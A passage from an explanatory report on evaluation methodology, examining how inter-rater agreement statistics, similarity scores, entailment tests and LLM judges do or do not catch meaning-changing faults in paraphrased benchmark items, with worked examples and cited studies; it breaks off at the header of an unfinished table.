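If one rater gives every item the most common label, kappa is zero however often the two raters agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the raters agreed on 13 of 14 items, but kappa was 0.00.

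The effect also explains why, in Vahtola and colleagues' study, Fleiss' kappa was lower for whether a pair was a paraphrase (0.53) than for whether it followed the requested change (0.71). Raters said yes more often to the paraphrase question. Given how often they said yes to each question, both values correspond to about 88% raw agreement, so the lower kappa doesn't show that people found meaning harder to judge.

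The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid this problem. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), he objected that kappa estimates chance agreement as if raters had assigned every label at random. AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, Pₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "same" ratings. This estimate cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the ratings become more one-sided. In the first set it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

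Some statisticians think kappa should fall when nearly all the items are alike. Kraemer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure in that case. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa, because it rests on a different model of chance. The first set in the table partly supports these critics. The raters flagged eight pairs between them but agreed on only two of those. An AC1 of 0.93 does not show that disagreement, which matters to an evaluator looking for faults. Publishing the four counts would let readers see both the high overall agreement and the disagreement over flagged pairs.

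The choice of items can also raise kappa. Romanou and colleagues included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, so that raters would use the whole scale. If both raters in the invented example also rejected five obviously bad pairs, kappa for the first set would rise from 0.37 to 0.67, although their agreement on the real rewrites would be no better.

### Agreement is not the share of sound rewrites

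Agreement statistics measure how consistently raters judge the rewrites, not how many rewrites preserved the meaning. Two raters agree perfectly if both overlook that the sweating is missing from a rewrite, or if both reject the same half of the set for good reasons. Faghih and colleagues' figure of 92% to 98% compares people's judgements with a filter's, not with each other's.

*Brittlebench* reports a model judge and human raters, and the model reported damage from edits much less often. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check typos, deleted words and similar edits. It judged that 99.8% of cases kept the information needed to reach the correct answer, so it reported damage in only 0.2%. Three people judged a smaller sample, and their raw agreement was 89.2%. When two raters disagree, one of them must have reported damage, so disagreement on 10.8% of pairs means that the raters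 reported damage in at least 5.4% of pairs on average.

### How many pairs are enough?

If a rater checks 100 randomly chosen pairs and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a share p of all the rewrites is faulty, the probability of drawing 100 sound ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. For a sample of n pairs with no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate at the same confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

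This assumes the rater notices every fault. If raters notice only 70%, the limit rises to 3% ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3%. To bring the limit down to 1%, an evaluator needs 300 clean pairs from a perfect rater, or about 430 from one who notices 70% of faults. The evaluator can measure that share by planting known faults among the pairs.

Small samples leave the fault rate very uncertain. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, the raters checked 20 paraphrases and found one fault in English, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Even when reviewers check every item, they may miss some faults. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's study, 7% of items needed changes. If their reviewer noticed 70% of the faults, then 10% of the items were faulty at first and 3% still were after the review.

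Whether a 4.3% fault rate matters depends on how often the tested model changes its answer within a pair. Faulty rewrites could account for only about a tenth of the changes if the model's answer changes on 40% of pairs, but most of them if it changes on 5%.

The calculation also treats the pairs as independent draws from one population. Five paraphrases of the same question may share a fault, and Vahtola and colleagues' results suggest that faults cluster in a few kinds of rewriting. An evaluator who uses several kinds of rewriting should therefore sample pairs from each kind separately.

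### Attention, long texts and expertise

The number of faults raters miss depends partly on how difficult the texts are. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) trained online workers to spot where the host of a news interview paraphrases a guest. Of the 347 who started, 95 gave up, and half of the remaining 252 failed a comprehension or attention check. Even the lead author sometimes disagreed with their own earlier labels.

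Steen and Markert's raters, by contrast, missed only one attention check in 121 batches. The checks were easy because one of the two options paraphrased a completely different question. A rater who passes such a check is reading the text but might still overlook a missing symptom.

Those raters took a median of 7 minutes and 16 seconds for a batch of 32 comparisons, or less than 14 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 paraphrases would take nearly four hours, and a triage vignette takes longer to compare than a one-line question. Direct evidence on fatigue is scarce. Steen and Markert allowed each person only one batch, and Alhetelah and Ahmad report no repeat judgements by their single reviewer. Evaluators could check whether judgements change during a session by showing some early pairs again at the end.

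Raters have more facts to compare in long texts, and a missing fact is harder to notice than an altered one. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, raters highlighted the matching words in both speakers' turns. The same method should help with vignettes, because a rater who highlights every matching phrase would find nothing in the faulty rewrite to pair with "sweating heavily".

Raters' judgements also depend on how their instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Judging paraphrases may be especially open to interpretation. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human ratings across several language tasks, including translation and headline writing, and found the lowest overall agreement for paraphrasing.

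Only a specialist would notice some faults, such as confusing pneumothorax with atelectasis, which have near-identical everyday names. Rewrites into a dialect need raters who speak it natively. But experts do not always agree. *PARADE* (2020), a collection of paraphrases that require knowledge of computer science, used raters with that background and took the majority of three judgements as the correct label. The average rater's kappa with those labels was only 0.65, even though each rater's own vote had helped to decide them. When two of the three raters on a pair had a kappa below 0.4, the five best raters labelled the pair again.

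## What do similarity scores and entailment tests catch and miss?

People can carefully compare a few hundred rewrites with their originals, but an evaluation may need tens of thousands. Evaluators filter rewrites automatically and often have people check only a sample. Some filters use a similarity score, which measures how alike two texts are. Others use an entailment test, in which a model estimates whether each text follows from the other.

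### How the similarity scores work

The numbers that an embedding model assigns to a text form a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

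The evaluator accepts a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original reaches a chosen threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states this rule formally and lists edits the rule should reject, such as swapping the subject and object, attaching an adjective to a different noun, or adding a negation.

BERTScore compares texts piece by piece. It gives a vector to every token (a word or part of a word), taking the surrounding words into account. As Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, set out, it then finds the most similar token in the other text for each token and averages those similarities:

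score(s, ŝ) = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, ŵⱼ)

Here w₁ to wₘ are the tokens of one text and ŵⱼ are those of the other. A second pass runs in the opposite direction. Researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

The triage message from earlier shows how little a lost fact can change a similarity score. The original has 38 words, and the faulty paraphrase leaves out the sweating. Suppose 36 of those words have a match of 0.95 in the paraphrase, while the best matches for "sweating" and "heavily" are only 0.50. The average from original to paraphrase is then 0.926. Every word in the paraphrase still has a match of 0.95 in the original, so F1 is 0.938. Losing the symptom lowers the score by about 0.01, and an ordinary change of vocabulary might lower it more.

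### Why a reversed meaning can score high

Similarity scores can miss a negation because it changes a sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place. In four examples in *SITAR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, deleting one "not" left BERTScore between 0.95 and 0.99, even when the deletion changed whether somebody would attend a meeting. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a version that inserted "not", but only 0.96 with an affirmative version that differed by two words.

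Similarity scores can also misjudge numbers. Huang and colleagues found that BERTScore rated "Revenue increased by 4%" as more similar to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). BERTScore splits 3.56 into several tokens, while 4 and 40 are single tokens that match each other well.

They then changed the numbers in thousands of financial sentences and checked whether BERTScore rated the version with the closest number above the one with the most distant number. It failed in about 8% of cases when the numbers changed at random and 17% when they changed by set rules, such as moving a date or multiplying by ten. When the comparison involved two different sentences, BERTScore ranked the rule-based changes correctly only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

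Similarity scores can be especially poor at catching swapped names. *REBEAL* (2026) tested translation metrics on deliberately corrupted texts. BERTScore failed on 95% of cases with swapped names, and on average scored the corrupted text above the correct one. It failed on at most 5% of cases in every other category. MetricX-24, a newer translation metric, failed on 23% of the swapped-name cases.

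Raising the similarity threshold may not solve the problem, because edits that break the meaning can also score high. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a filter in working software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The filter accepts any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. It accepted all 56 meaning-breaking edits that Frias tested, with scores from 0.83 to almost 1. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The filter did especially badly on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should".

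No threshold would have worked much better, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99, the same range as the faulty ones. Changing one word is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful rewording may replace most of the words. In another of Frias's test sets, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared only 6%.

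These test sets were small, and one annotator labelled them. They also don't show that embeddings ignore negation, because the two best models ranked the paraphrase above the reversal in roughly 79% to 90% of comparisons when Frias matched the two for the number of words shared with the original. But the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared, so no single threshold suited both light and heavy rewording.

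Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested whether current embedding models place a translation of an English text closer to the original than to a version with one controlled change. Across three collections covering more than 275 languages, negation was the easiest change to detect. Models did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, used an antonym, or replaced a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

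Longer texts were harder, even though the edit always affected a single sentence. In one collection, accuracy was 9.4% lower on texts of several sentences than on single sentences, and 15.4% lower on paragraphs. This ranking task is also easier than filtering, which requires deciding whether one rewrite's score is high enough without another rewrite to compare it with.

### AEON and the comparison of local patches

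An older method, *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), tried to stop the unchanged words from hiding the edit. The paper studied tests that replaced words in a text and assumed the correct label stayed the same. Three people judged each of 500 apparent model errors sampled from these tests. In 44% of them, people gave the altered text a different label from the one the test assumed, so the reported error was a false alarm.

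AEON locates each changed word and takes a patch of five tokens, the changed one and two on either side. It computes the cosine between the old and new patch, and another between the two whole texts. The final score is

0.1 × lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × average patch similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity

Changing "powerful" to "terrible" in "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking gave a score of 0.58, well below the threshold. Comparing only the changed words would be less reliable, because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In the paper, the cosine is 0.846 between "accept" and "reject" and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack".

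Huang and colleagues set AEON's thresholds separately for each task, at 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for inference between sentences and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions are equivalent. The same edit can matter for one task and not another. For example, changing where a reviewer watched a film from home to a cinema doesn't affect whether the reviewer liked it, but it does affect whether the reviewer went out. Filtering for similarity and natural wording cut the share of apparent errors that were really faults in the test from 44% to 26.2%.

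AEON was built for word substitution, and it matches patches of the original and rewritten sentences by position. If a language model reorders a sentence, AEON would compare unrelated words, so its scores and thresholds don't carry over to freely written paraphrases.

### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. An NLI model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. A bidirectional test uses the model twice:

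1. Enter the original as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment.
2. Swap the two texts and record the probability again.
3. Accept the rewrite only if both probabilities reach the threshold.

Take the sentence "He feels sick and has been sweating heavily", with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.80:

| Rewrite | Original → rewrite | Rewrite → original | Result |
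|---|---|---|---|
| He feels sick. | 0.98 | 0.04 | Reject |
| He feels sick and has been sweating heavily for two hours. | 0.07 | 0.97 | Reject |
| He's feeling sick and, my God, the sweat is pouring off him. | 0.91 | 0.93 | Accept |

The short version, "He feels sick", passes the first call because it follows from the original, but it fails the second because the sweating can't be inferred from it. The version that adds "two hours" fails the first call because the original doesn't mention a duration. A rewrite in which he has *not* been sweating would contradict the original and fail both calls.

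The last rewrite passes because it reports the same facts, though in a more alarmed tone. That suits a counterfactual test where tone is the target attribute, but in an invariance test it is an off-target change that the filter has missed. Every correct gender swap fails, because "a man" and "a woman" contradict each other. The evaluator would first have to replace both with "a patient" before comparing the rest.

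Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, used such a filter, with a threshold of 0.80, to select training data for a Vietnamese paraphrasing model. Of 296,081 candidate pairs, the filter rejected 57,116 because the rewrite did not follow from the original and 31,307 because the original did not follow from the rewrite. When asked for heavy rewording, a model trained on unfiltered pairs reworded enough without losing meaning 54% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on filtered pairs. The meaning check used a second NLI model, however, so it could miss some of the same errors as the filter.

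### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold removes more faulty rewrites but also discards more good ones. Here is an invented set of 1,000 rewrites, of which 100 are faulty:

| Threshold | Faulty rewrites accepted | Sound rewrites discarded | Faulty share of accepted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 135 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 400 | 1.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another 12 faulty rewrites but also removes 265 sound ones. Researchers describe this trade-off in terms of precision (the share of accepted rewrites that are sound) and recall (the share of sound rewrites that the filter accepts). *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the same pattern for the confidence threshold of an LLM judge.

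Many researchers choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *SPARTA* (2025) did so for paraphrased instructions to image models, using a recent embedding model and human labels. The best F1 was 0.749, at a cosine similarity of 0.825, where precision was 0.671. At that threshold, the filter kept about 85% of the sound paraphrases, but a third of what it accepted was not a paraphrase. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but precision should matter more to an evaluator who plans to report every changed answer as fragility.

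Chataigner and colleagues also tuned their filters on human labels. Changing the BERTScore threshold hardly affected the results, so they relied on sentence embeddings with a threshold of 0.75, plus checks that the wording was natural and that the model had followed the instruction. The combined filter's precision was 93% for formal rewrites but 43% for rewrites that switched between active and passive voice. Many faults in the active-passive rewrites were failures to follow the instruction, so 43% is not the share that kept the meaning. Still, a filter can work badly on one kind of rewrite without this being clear from its overall precision.

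Entailment thresholds also vary between studies. For example, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires a probability above 0.75 in each direction. These thresholds aren't comparable between models, because two models can give the same pair quite different probabilities.

### Where entailment tests go wrong

Entailment relates statements that can be true or false. Instructions and questions, such as "Should he go to an emergency department today?", can't be either. NLI models still return a probability for them, but it can be misleading. Nguyen found that models trained on data with almost no questions turned 16% to 26% of the questions they were told to paraphrase into statements, some of which answered the question. Of these statements, 60% to 68% passed the entailment test in both directions. For example, a question about what constraints a monarch faces became the claim that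 a monarch's power is restricted.

Nguyen suggests also checking that the output is still a question. That would catch these cases but miss rewrites that ask a different question. One rewrite that passed changed "Where are diamonds mined?" to "Where are diamonds found?", but diamonds are also found in places where nobody mines them. An evaluator could instead convert both versions into statements, such as "The writer asks whether he should go to an emergency department today," before testing them.

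Some inferences depend on background knowledge, such as whether "collapsed lung" entails "pneumothorax", and a model trained on everyday sentences may get them wrong in either direction. Models can also perform badly on text unlike the examples used to develop the test. In Frias's audit, an NLI model ranked a faithful rewrite above a faulty one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions but only 53% on a set written separately, where chance is 50%. The second set had only 30 faulty and 10 faithful rewrites, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

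The entailment test also rejects pairs that mean the same thing. Nguyen reports that the NLI model was wrong about roughly half the pairs it rejected in both directions, so Nguyen had a language model confirm that these pairs differed in meaning before using them as examples.

Some low entailment scores are correct, though. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, for example, a model might answer "Charles Darwin" or give a full sentence that adds the year of publication. The average entailment probability over both directions was 0.291, while the paper's measure gave 0.801. The higher score makes sense for comparing answers, since both are right. But adding a year to a rewritten test item changes its content, so the entailment test correctly rejects it.

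### What a strict filter leaves behind

Near-copies pass almost any similarity filter, so a strict filter can leave an evaluation with rewrites that barely differ from the originals. When Nguyen tried a BERTScore threshold of 0.8, it removed every heavily reworded pair. The final pipeline used a threshold of 0.30, only to discard obviously bad rewrites.

A strict filter that rejects a larger share of heavy rewrites than light ones biases the sample if heavier rewording changes more answers. Suppose 1,000 rewrites all keep their meaning, and the tested model changes its answer on 10% of the 700 light ones and 30% of the 300 heavy ones. The overall flip rate is 16%. If the filter keeps 600 of the light rewrites and 50 of the heavy ones, with the same flip rates in each group, the overall rate falls to about 11.5%, although the tested model hasn't changed.

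An evaluator can reveal this bias by measuring how much each rewrite changed the wording and reporting pass and flip rates separately for light and heavy rewrites. Nguyen's measure of rewording combines changes in syllables and grammatical structure. It doesn't measure meaning, so the evaluator can use it alongside an entailment test without counting meaning twice.

### Checking one claim at a time

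Entailment models, like embeddings, can miss a change in one part of a long text. To catch such changes, an evaluator can split both versions into single claims, then test whether each claim in the original follows from the rewrite and each claim in the rewrite follows from the original.

The triage message contains about seven claims: the patient's age, his sex, the ache and when it began, the nausea, the sweating, the tablets, and what the writer is asking. Six pass when tested against the faulty paraphrase, and "he has been sweating heavily" fails. The evaluator learns which fact is missing, and the six that pass can't raise the seventh's score.

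Michail and colleagues used a simpler version that works by sentence. They wanted edits that changed the meaning, so they ran an NLI model on the edited sentence and again on the whole paragraph, and discarded the edit if either check failed to confirm a change. They inspected 200 pairs from each of their three collections and judged 99% to 100% valid. This is encouraging, but the edits were designed to change the meaning, so most would probably have been valid without the NLI checks. Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning is harder, because it requires ruling out every accidental change.

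Splitting texts into claims also has drawbacks. If each version has seven claims, 14 tests are needed. If each test wrongly fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 25% of sound rewrites will fail at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁴). Splitting also loses the connections between claims. "He took the tablets and then felt sick" and "He felt sick and then took the tablets" contain the same two events in a different order, which could matter to a doctor. It is therefore still useful to compare the whole texts at the end.

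### High similarity in the "Prompt Lottery" study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether models that grade other models' answers give the same grades when their instructions are paraphrased. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each grading prompt, and the study checked them with both similarity scores and human validation. The average cosine similarity between versions was 0.93, above the 0.80 threshold that the paper describes as commonly used, although the versions shared only about 38% of their words.

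Three people then judged whether each pair of prompts required the same grading task. The raters largely agreed with each other (kappa = 0.78), and their average rating of 76 out of 100 suggests that they consistently saw some difference. An average cosine also doesn't show how similar the worst pairs are.

Agreement between grades was high when the researchers repeated an identical prompt (kappa 0.89) but fell well below 0.5 across paraphrases. Similarity between two prompts did not predict how well their grades agreed (r = −0.11). The researchers take this as evidence that the models respond to surface wording. But the similarities they discuss all lay between 0.92 and 0.95, which is too narrow a range to predict much.

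Agreement may also have been low because the prompts differ in meaning. One prompt for grading general quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria. Its supposed equivalents list coherence and informativeness, or accuracy and completeness. A grader could follow each prompt faithfully and still give a creative but incomplete answer different marks. Average kappa for this group was 0.28. In another pair, where kappa was 0.31, one prompt uses the criterion "understandable" and the other uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard.

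The prompts asking whether the evidence supports an answer state almost the same criterion every time, and they had the highest agreement, at 0.69. But the grading tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't separate content drift from wording sensitivity. Listing the criteria in each prompt and checking them one by one would have revealed the differences that were missed when the prompts were compared by cosine similarity, which was 0.93.

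## Can a language model judge whether a rewrite kept the meaning?

An evaluator can also ask a language model whether the original and the rewrite mean the same thing. An LLM judge can compare questions and instructions directly, which an entailment test can't, and the evaluator can tell it which differences matter. But its verdicts depend on how the evaluator words the prompt, and most published tests of judges don't measure how many subtle faults the judges miss.

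### Setting up a judge

The simplest judge answers yes or no. *Guarding the Meaning*, a study of models that check whether other models' answers are safe, asks its judge whether two sentences express the same meaning "regardless of style". The prompt warns about negations and ends with "Be strict", but it names no other kind of fault. A fuller prompt lists everything that the rewrite has to keep. For the triage message, it might read:

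> Compare the two messages. For each item below, quote the matching words from both messages and say whether they agree: the patient's age and sex; each symptom and when it began; medicines and other conditions; all numbers; anything the writer denies; how certain the writer is; what the writer asks, and any limits on the answer. If an item differs or is missing from one message, answer "changed". Otherwise answer "same".

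With the faulty paraphrase, the judge should quote "has been sweating heavily" from the original and find no match in the rewrite. It could still invent a match, but a simple program can check that every quotation occurs in the text. For a gender swap, the evaluator removes sex from the list and tells the judge to ignore pronouns. Tone is harder to exempt, because more anxious wording can also suggest a worse symptom.

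Other judges give a grade. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that operate software tools, such as a function that books an appointment. Its judge gives a rewrite 5 if the intent and information are identical, and 4 if a small loss would not change the correct tool call. It gives 3 if a constraint or a parameter (a value the tool needs) has become ambiguous, 2 if the intent has shifted, and 1 if the intent is broken.

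In practice, this judge mostly checked whether the correct tool call stayed the same. It gave a 5 to "What is the date today?" as a rewrite of "What day is it today?" because both need the same tool. That is reasonable for this benchmark, but "Thursday" would answer the original question and not the rewrite.

The evaluator uses the verdicts to filter the rewrites, discarding those that fail, requesting new ones, or sending doubtful cases to a person. If the model gives grades, the evaluator also has to choose the lowest acceptable score.

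### How the question changes the verdict

Changing a few words in the prompt can make a judge much stricter. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model, whether pairs of sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content", changing only that phrase between prompts. They used five collections with no paraphrases, two with only paraphrases, and 338 very similar pairs that they labelled themselves.

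| Wording of the question | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected | Errors on the 338 similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% | 56.2% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% | 41.7% |

Asking the judge about semantic equivalence instead of paraphrases removed most of the wrong acceptances but more than tripled the wrong rejections. Raising a filter's threshold has the same effect, but evaluators may not realise that the wording of a prompt also changes how strict the judge is. Adding four example pairs to the "paraphrases" prompt made the judge stricter too. It then accepted 2.1% of non-paraphrases and rejected 31.6% of paraphrases.

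Some of the rejections may have been correct. One of the two paraphrase collections matches sentences from easier and harder versions of the same article, and the researchers acknowledge that it is noisy. Linguists wrote the examples in the other collection to have identical meanings. The model rejected 9.0%, 34.7% and 35.3% of those examples under the three prompts, so the stricter wordings still led it to reject many sound paraphrases.

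The 338 similar pairs are a better test of subtle faults. They come from a benchmark whose raters had given each of these pairs at least 4 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. A semantics researcher and a student judged that only 109 of the 338 (32%) were paraphrases. Their agreement before discussion was 0.63 (kappa), and they counted the 13 pairs they couldn't settle as non-paraphrases. A judge that always answered "no" would have been wrong on 32% of these pairs, a lower error rate than Llama had with any of the three prompts.

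The judge made some mistakes under all three prompts. It accepted "The threat that was coming was not from sleeper cells" as equivalent to a sentence calling sleeper cells the only significant threat, and it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of its passive version. But in 92% of the cases where at least one prompt produced a wrong answer, another produced the right one. An evaluator who uses all three prompts and has a person review the pairs with mixed answers would therefore catch most of this judge's mistakes.

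Current models would make far fewer errors than Llama 3 8B, but the evaluator would still have to decide which standard to apply. The two human annotators also had to discuss 56 of the 338 pairs to reach agreement.

### What the tests of judges measured

Zhou and colleagues used gpt-5.4 to grade 196 randomly chosen pairs written by smaller OpenAI models. The average score was 4.94 for requests with added typos, 5.00 for reworded requests, 4.98 for reworded tool descriptions and 4.72 for reworded descriptions of tool parameters. No pair scored 2 or lower, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the rewrites preserve intent.

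However, a score of 3 already means that something the tool needs has become ambiguous. The published averages and examples imply that three of the 46 parameter descriptions (6.5%) scored 3. One replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a tested model could reasonably enter 9 for a standard deviation of 3. Another replaced the duration of an acceleration with the time needed to reach maximum speed. Typos and rewording lowered the tested models' accuracy by less than 5%, so a few ambiguous descriptions could account for a noticeable part of that drop.

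The judge found these faults, but the audit can't show how many others the judge missed, because the paper reports no human check of the scores and the sample contained no faults known in advance.

*Guarding the Meaning* compares its judge with human ratings. The judge was Qwen 1.5 4B, an even smaller model than Llama 3 8B, and the test used 1,379 sentence pairs from the same similarity benchmark. The paper counts a pair as equivalent if people rated it 4 or higher. By that standard, 64.1% of the pairs that the judge accepted were equivalent (its precision), and it accepted 57.1% of all the equivalent pairs (its recall). The paper's error counts also make it possible to work out how often the judge accepted pairs at different levels of similarity:

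| Human similarity rating | Pairs | Accepted by the judge | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 607 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 2.5 to just under 4 | 434 | 100 | 23.0% |
| 4 to 5 | 338 | 193 | 57.1% |

A faulty rewrite usually resembles its original closely, so the judge's good record on clearly different sentences is weak evidence of how well it catches faulty rewrites. The middle row is better evidence, and the judge accepted nearly a quarter of the pairs in it.

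Many pairs in the bottom row also differ in meaning. Michail, Clematide and Opitz relabelled the pairs rated 4 or higher and found that only 109 were paraphrases. They also counted 338 such pairs, so they are almost certainly the pairs in the bottom row. If no pair rated below 4 is a paraphrase, at most 109 of the 301 pairs that the judge accepted (36%) were paraphrases by the stricter standard. The test counts many pairs with subtle differences as equivalent, so a judge that notices the differences gets a worse score.

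*Guarding the Meaning* reports in its main text that the judge's precision is over 90% on high-similarity pairs. In the appendix, precision reaches that level when the researchers keep only the answers to which the judge gave a probability of at least 0.98. This leaves 24 accepted pairs, 22 of which count as equivalent, and lowers recall to 6.5%. Precision also passes 90% if pairs that people rated 3 out of 5 count as equivalent, but neither figure describes the judge's ordinary yes/no verdicts.

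ParaPLUIE, a measure of paraphrase quality from 2025, asks a language model a yes/no question about two texts. Its score depends only on how the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" compare, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. Suppose these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.05 for one rewrite, and 0.50 and 0.40 for another. The model would probably answer "yes" both times, but "yes" is 16 times as likely as "no" for the first rewrite and only 1.25 times as likely for the second. An evaluator could send the second to a person to check.

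*Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (2025) found that ordinary LLM judges assess revisions best, but that ParaPLUIE can check whether the meaning survived with less computation. In *-PLUIE*, Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) adapted ParaPLUIE's question to each task, which brought the scores closer to human ratings and kept computation low. A correlation with human ratings shows that a measure ranks texts roughly as people do, but it can be high even if the measure gives a good score to a rewrite that omits one symptom, because most of the variation comes from larger differences.

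### When the same model writes and judges

In *Guarding the Meaning*, the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases. This is convenient, but the model may miss its own errors. If it treats "the pain might be spreading" and "the pain is spreading" as equivalent, it may replace the first with the second and then approve the rewrite.

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, defends using the same model to write and check rewrites. Matera studies how company executives' language affects financial analysts' forecasts. Llama 3 70B rewrote executives' presentations, for instance to sound more confident or more optimistic, while keeping the figures. A second instance of the model scored the rewrites for these attributes and checked for invented figures and false statements. It then judged whether each rewrite had succeeded, answering "yes", "no" or "unable to determine",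 and Matera kept only those marked "yes". Matera argues that this prevents "semantic drift", that using one model family makes the comparisons more consistent, and that manual inspection would be laborious and subjective.

Consistency doesn't help if the writer and the judge make the same mistake. The definition of "yes" also focused on the intended change. It required a correct edit whose effect on the language was "clear and evident", and a rewrite could meet that requirement while adding content. One target attribute was guidance, meaning how specific and forward-looking a company's statements are. A model can hardly make a vague outlook more specific without adding information, so part of the measured effect of guidance may come from new promises rather than style.

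Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested whether the relation between the writing model and the judge matters. Their rewrites were meant to change the correct label of a text, for example by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. The judge read the rewritten text and chose a label, and the rewrite counted as successful if that label differed from the original's. Five models wrote the rewrites, and 15 models served as judges, with four kinds of relation to the writer:

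- the same model;
- another model from the same family;
- a "distilled" model, with the writer's size and architecture but trained on text from a stronger model;
- an independent model from another family, either with or without extra training on the dataset.

Ninety native English speakers labelled samples of 45 rewrites, and at least two people labelled each rewrite. The researchers then compared the share of successful rewrites according to each judge with the share according to people. Independent judges without extra training came closest to the human figure 2.17 times as often as they came furthest from it. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges. It was 0.54 for independent judges with extra training, although these were generally the most accurate at labelling the original datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge without extra training is the most reliable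 choice.

The size of the gaps gives weaker support for that conclusion. Across the paper's results, the figure from a model judging its own rewrites differed from people's by about 28 percentage points on average. For the two independent judges without extra training, the average was about 26 points for Phi-4 and 31 for Mistral-Large. The choice between these two judges therefore mattered more than the choice between either of them and the model that wrote the rewrites. Even the best judges were off by 22.78 points on average, and the paper recommends keeping people involved.

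The human labels were not very reliable either. The annotators' kappa was 0.55, and they judged that every rewrite in one of the three datasets had changed the label. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. In one rewrite of a baseball report, the model had added references to the stock market, but the text was still about the game. Human error may therefore explain some of the gap between the model judges and the annotators.

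The task also differs from checking a paraphrase, because these judges had to recognise one large, intended change in a single text, whereas a meaning check looks for small, unintended changes between two texts. The study doesn't measure how many faults a model misses in its own paraphrases. That would require giving the same faulty paraphrases to the model that wrote them and to an unrelated model. Using a different model as the judge is still an easy and sensible precaution, although unrelated models could miss some of the same faults because they are trained on much of the same text.

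### Full coverage and rare faults

The case for LLM judges is largely practical. A person needs several hours to review 1,000 one-line paraphrases. Longer texts take more time per rewrite, and the presentations in Matera's study average about 3,000 words, with six rewritten versions of each. An LLM judge can check every rewrite, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a sample. It also applies the same checklist to every pair without fatigue, though repeated runs can give different verdicts.

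A judge's stated reasons also make its verdicts easy to check. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the judge's explanation for one score of 3 cited the misspelt names "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith". A reviewer can confirm the misspellings in seconds and see that the rewriting model had not followed an instruction to leave proper nouns alone. But the explanation won't mention a fault the judge missed, so reviewers who read only the flagged pairs won't find it.

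A judge can also agree with people almost all the time and still miss the faults. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty and that an evaluator compares three invented judges:

| Judge | Faulty rewrites caught | Sound rewrites rejected | Agreement with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
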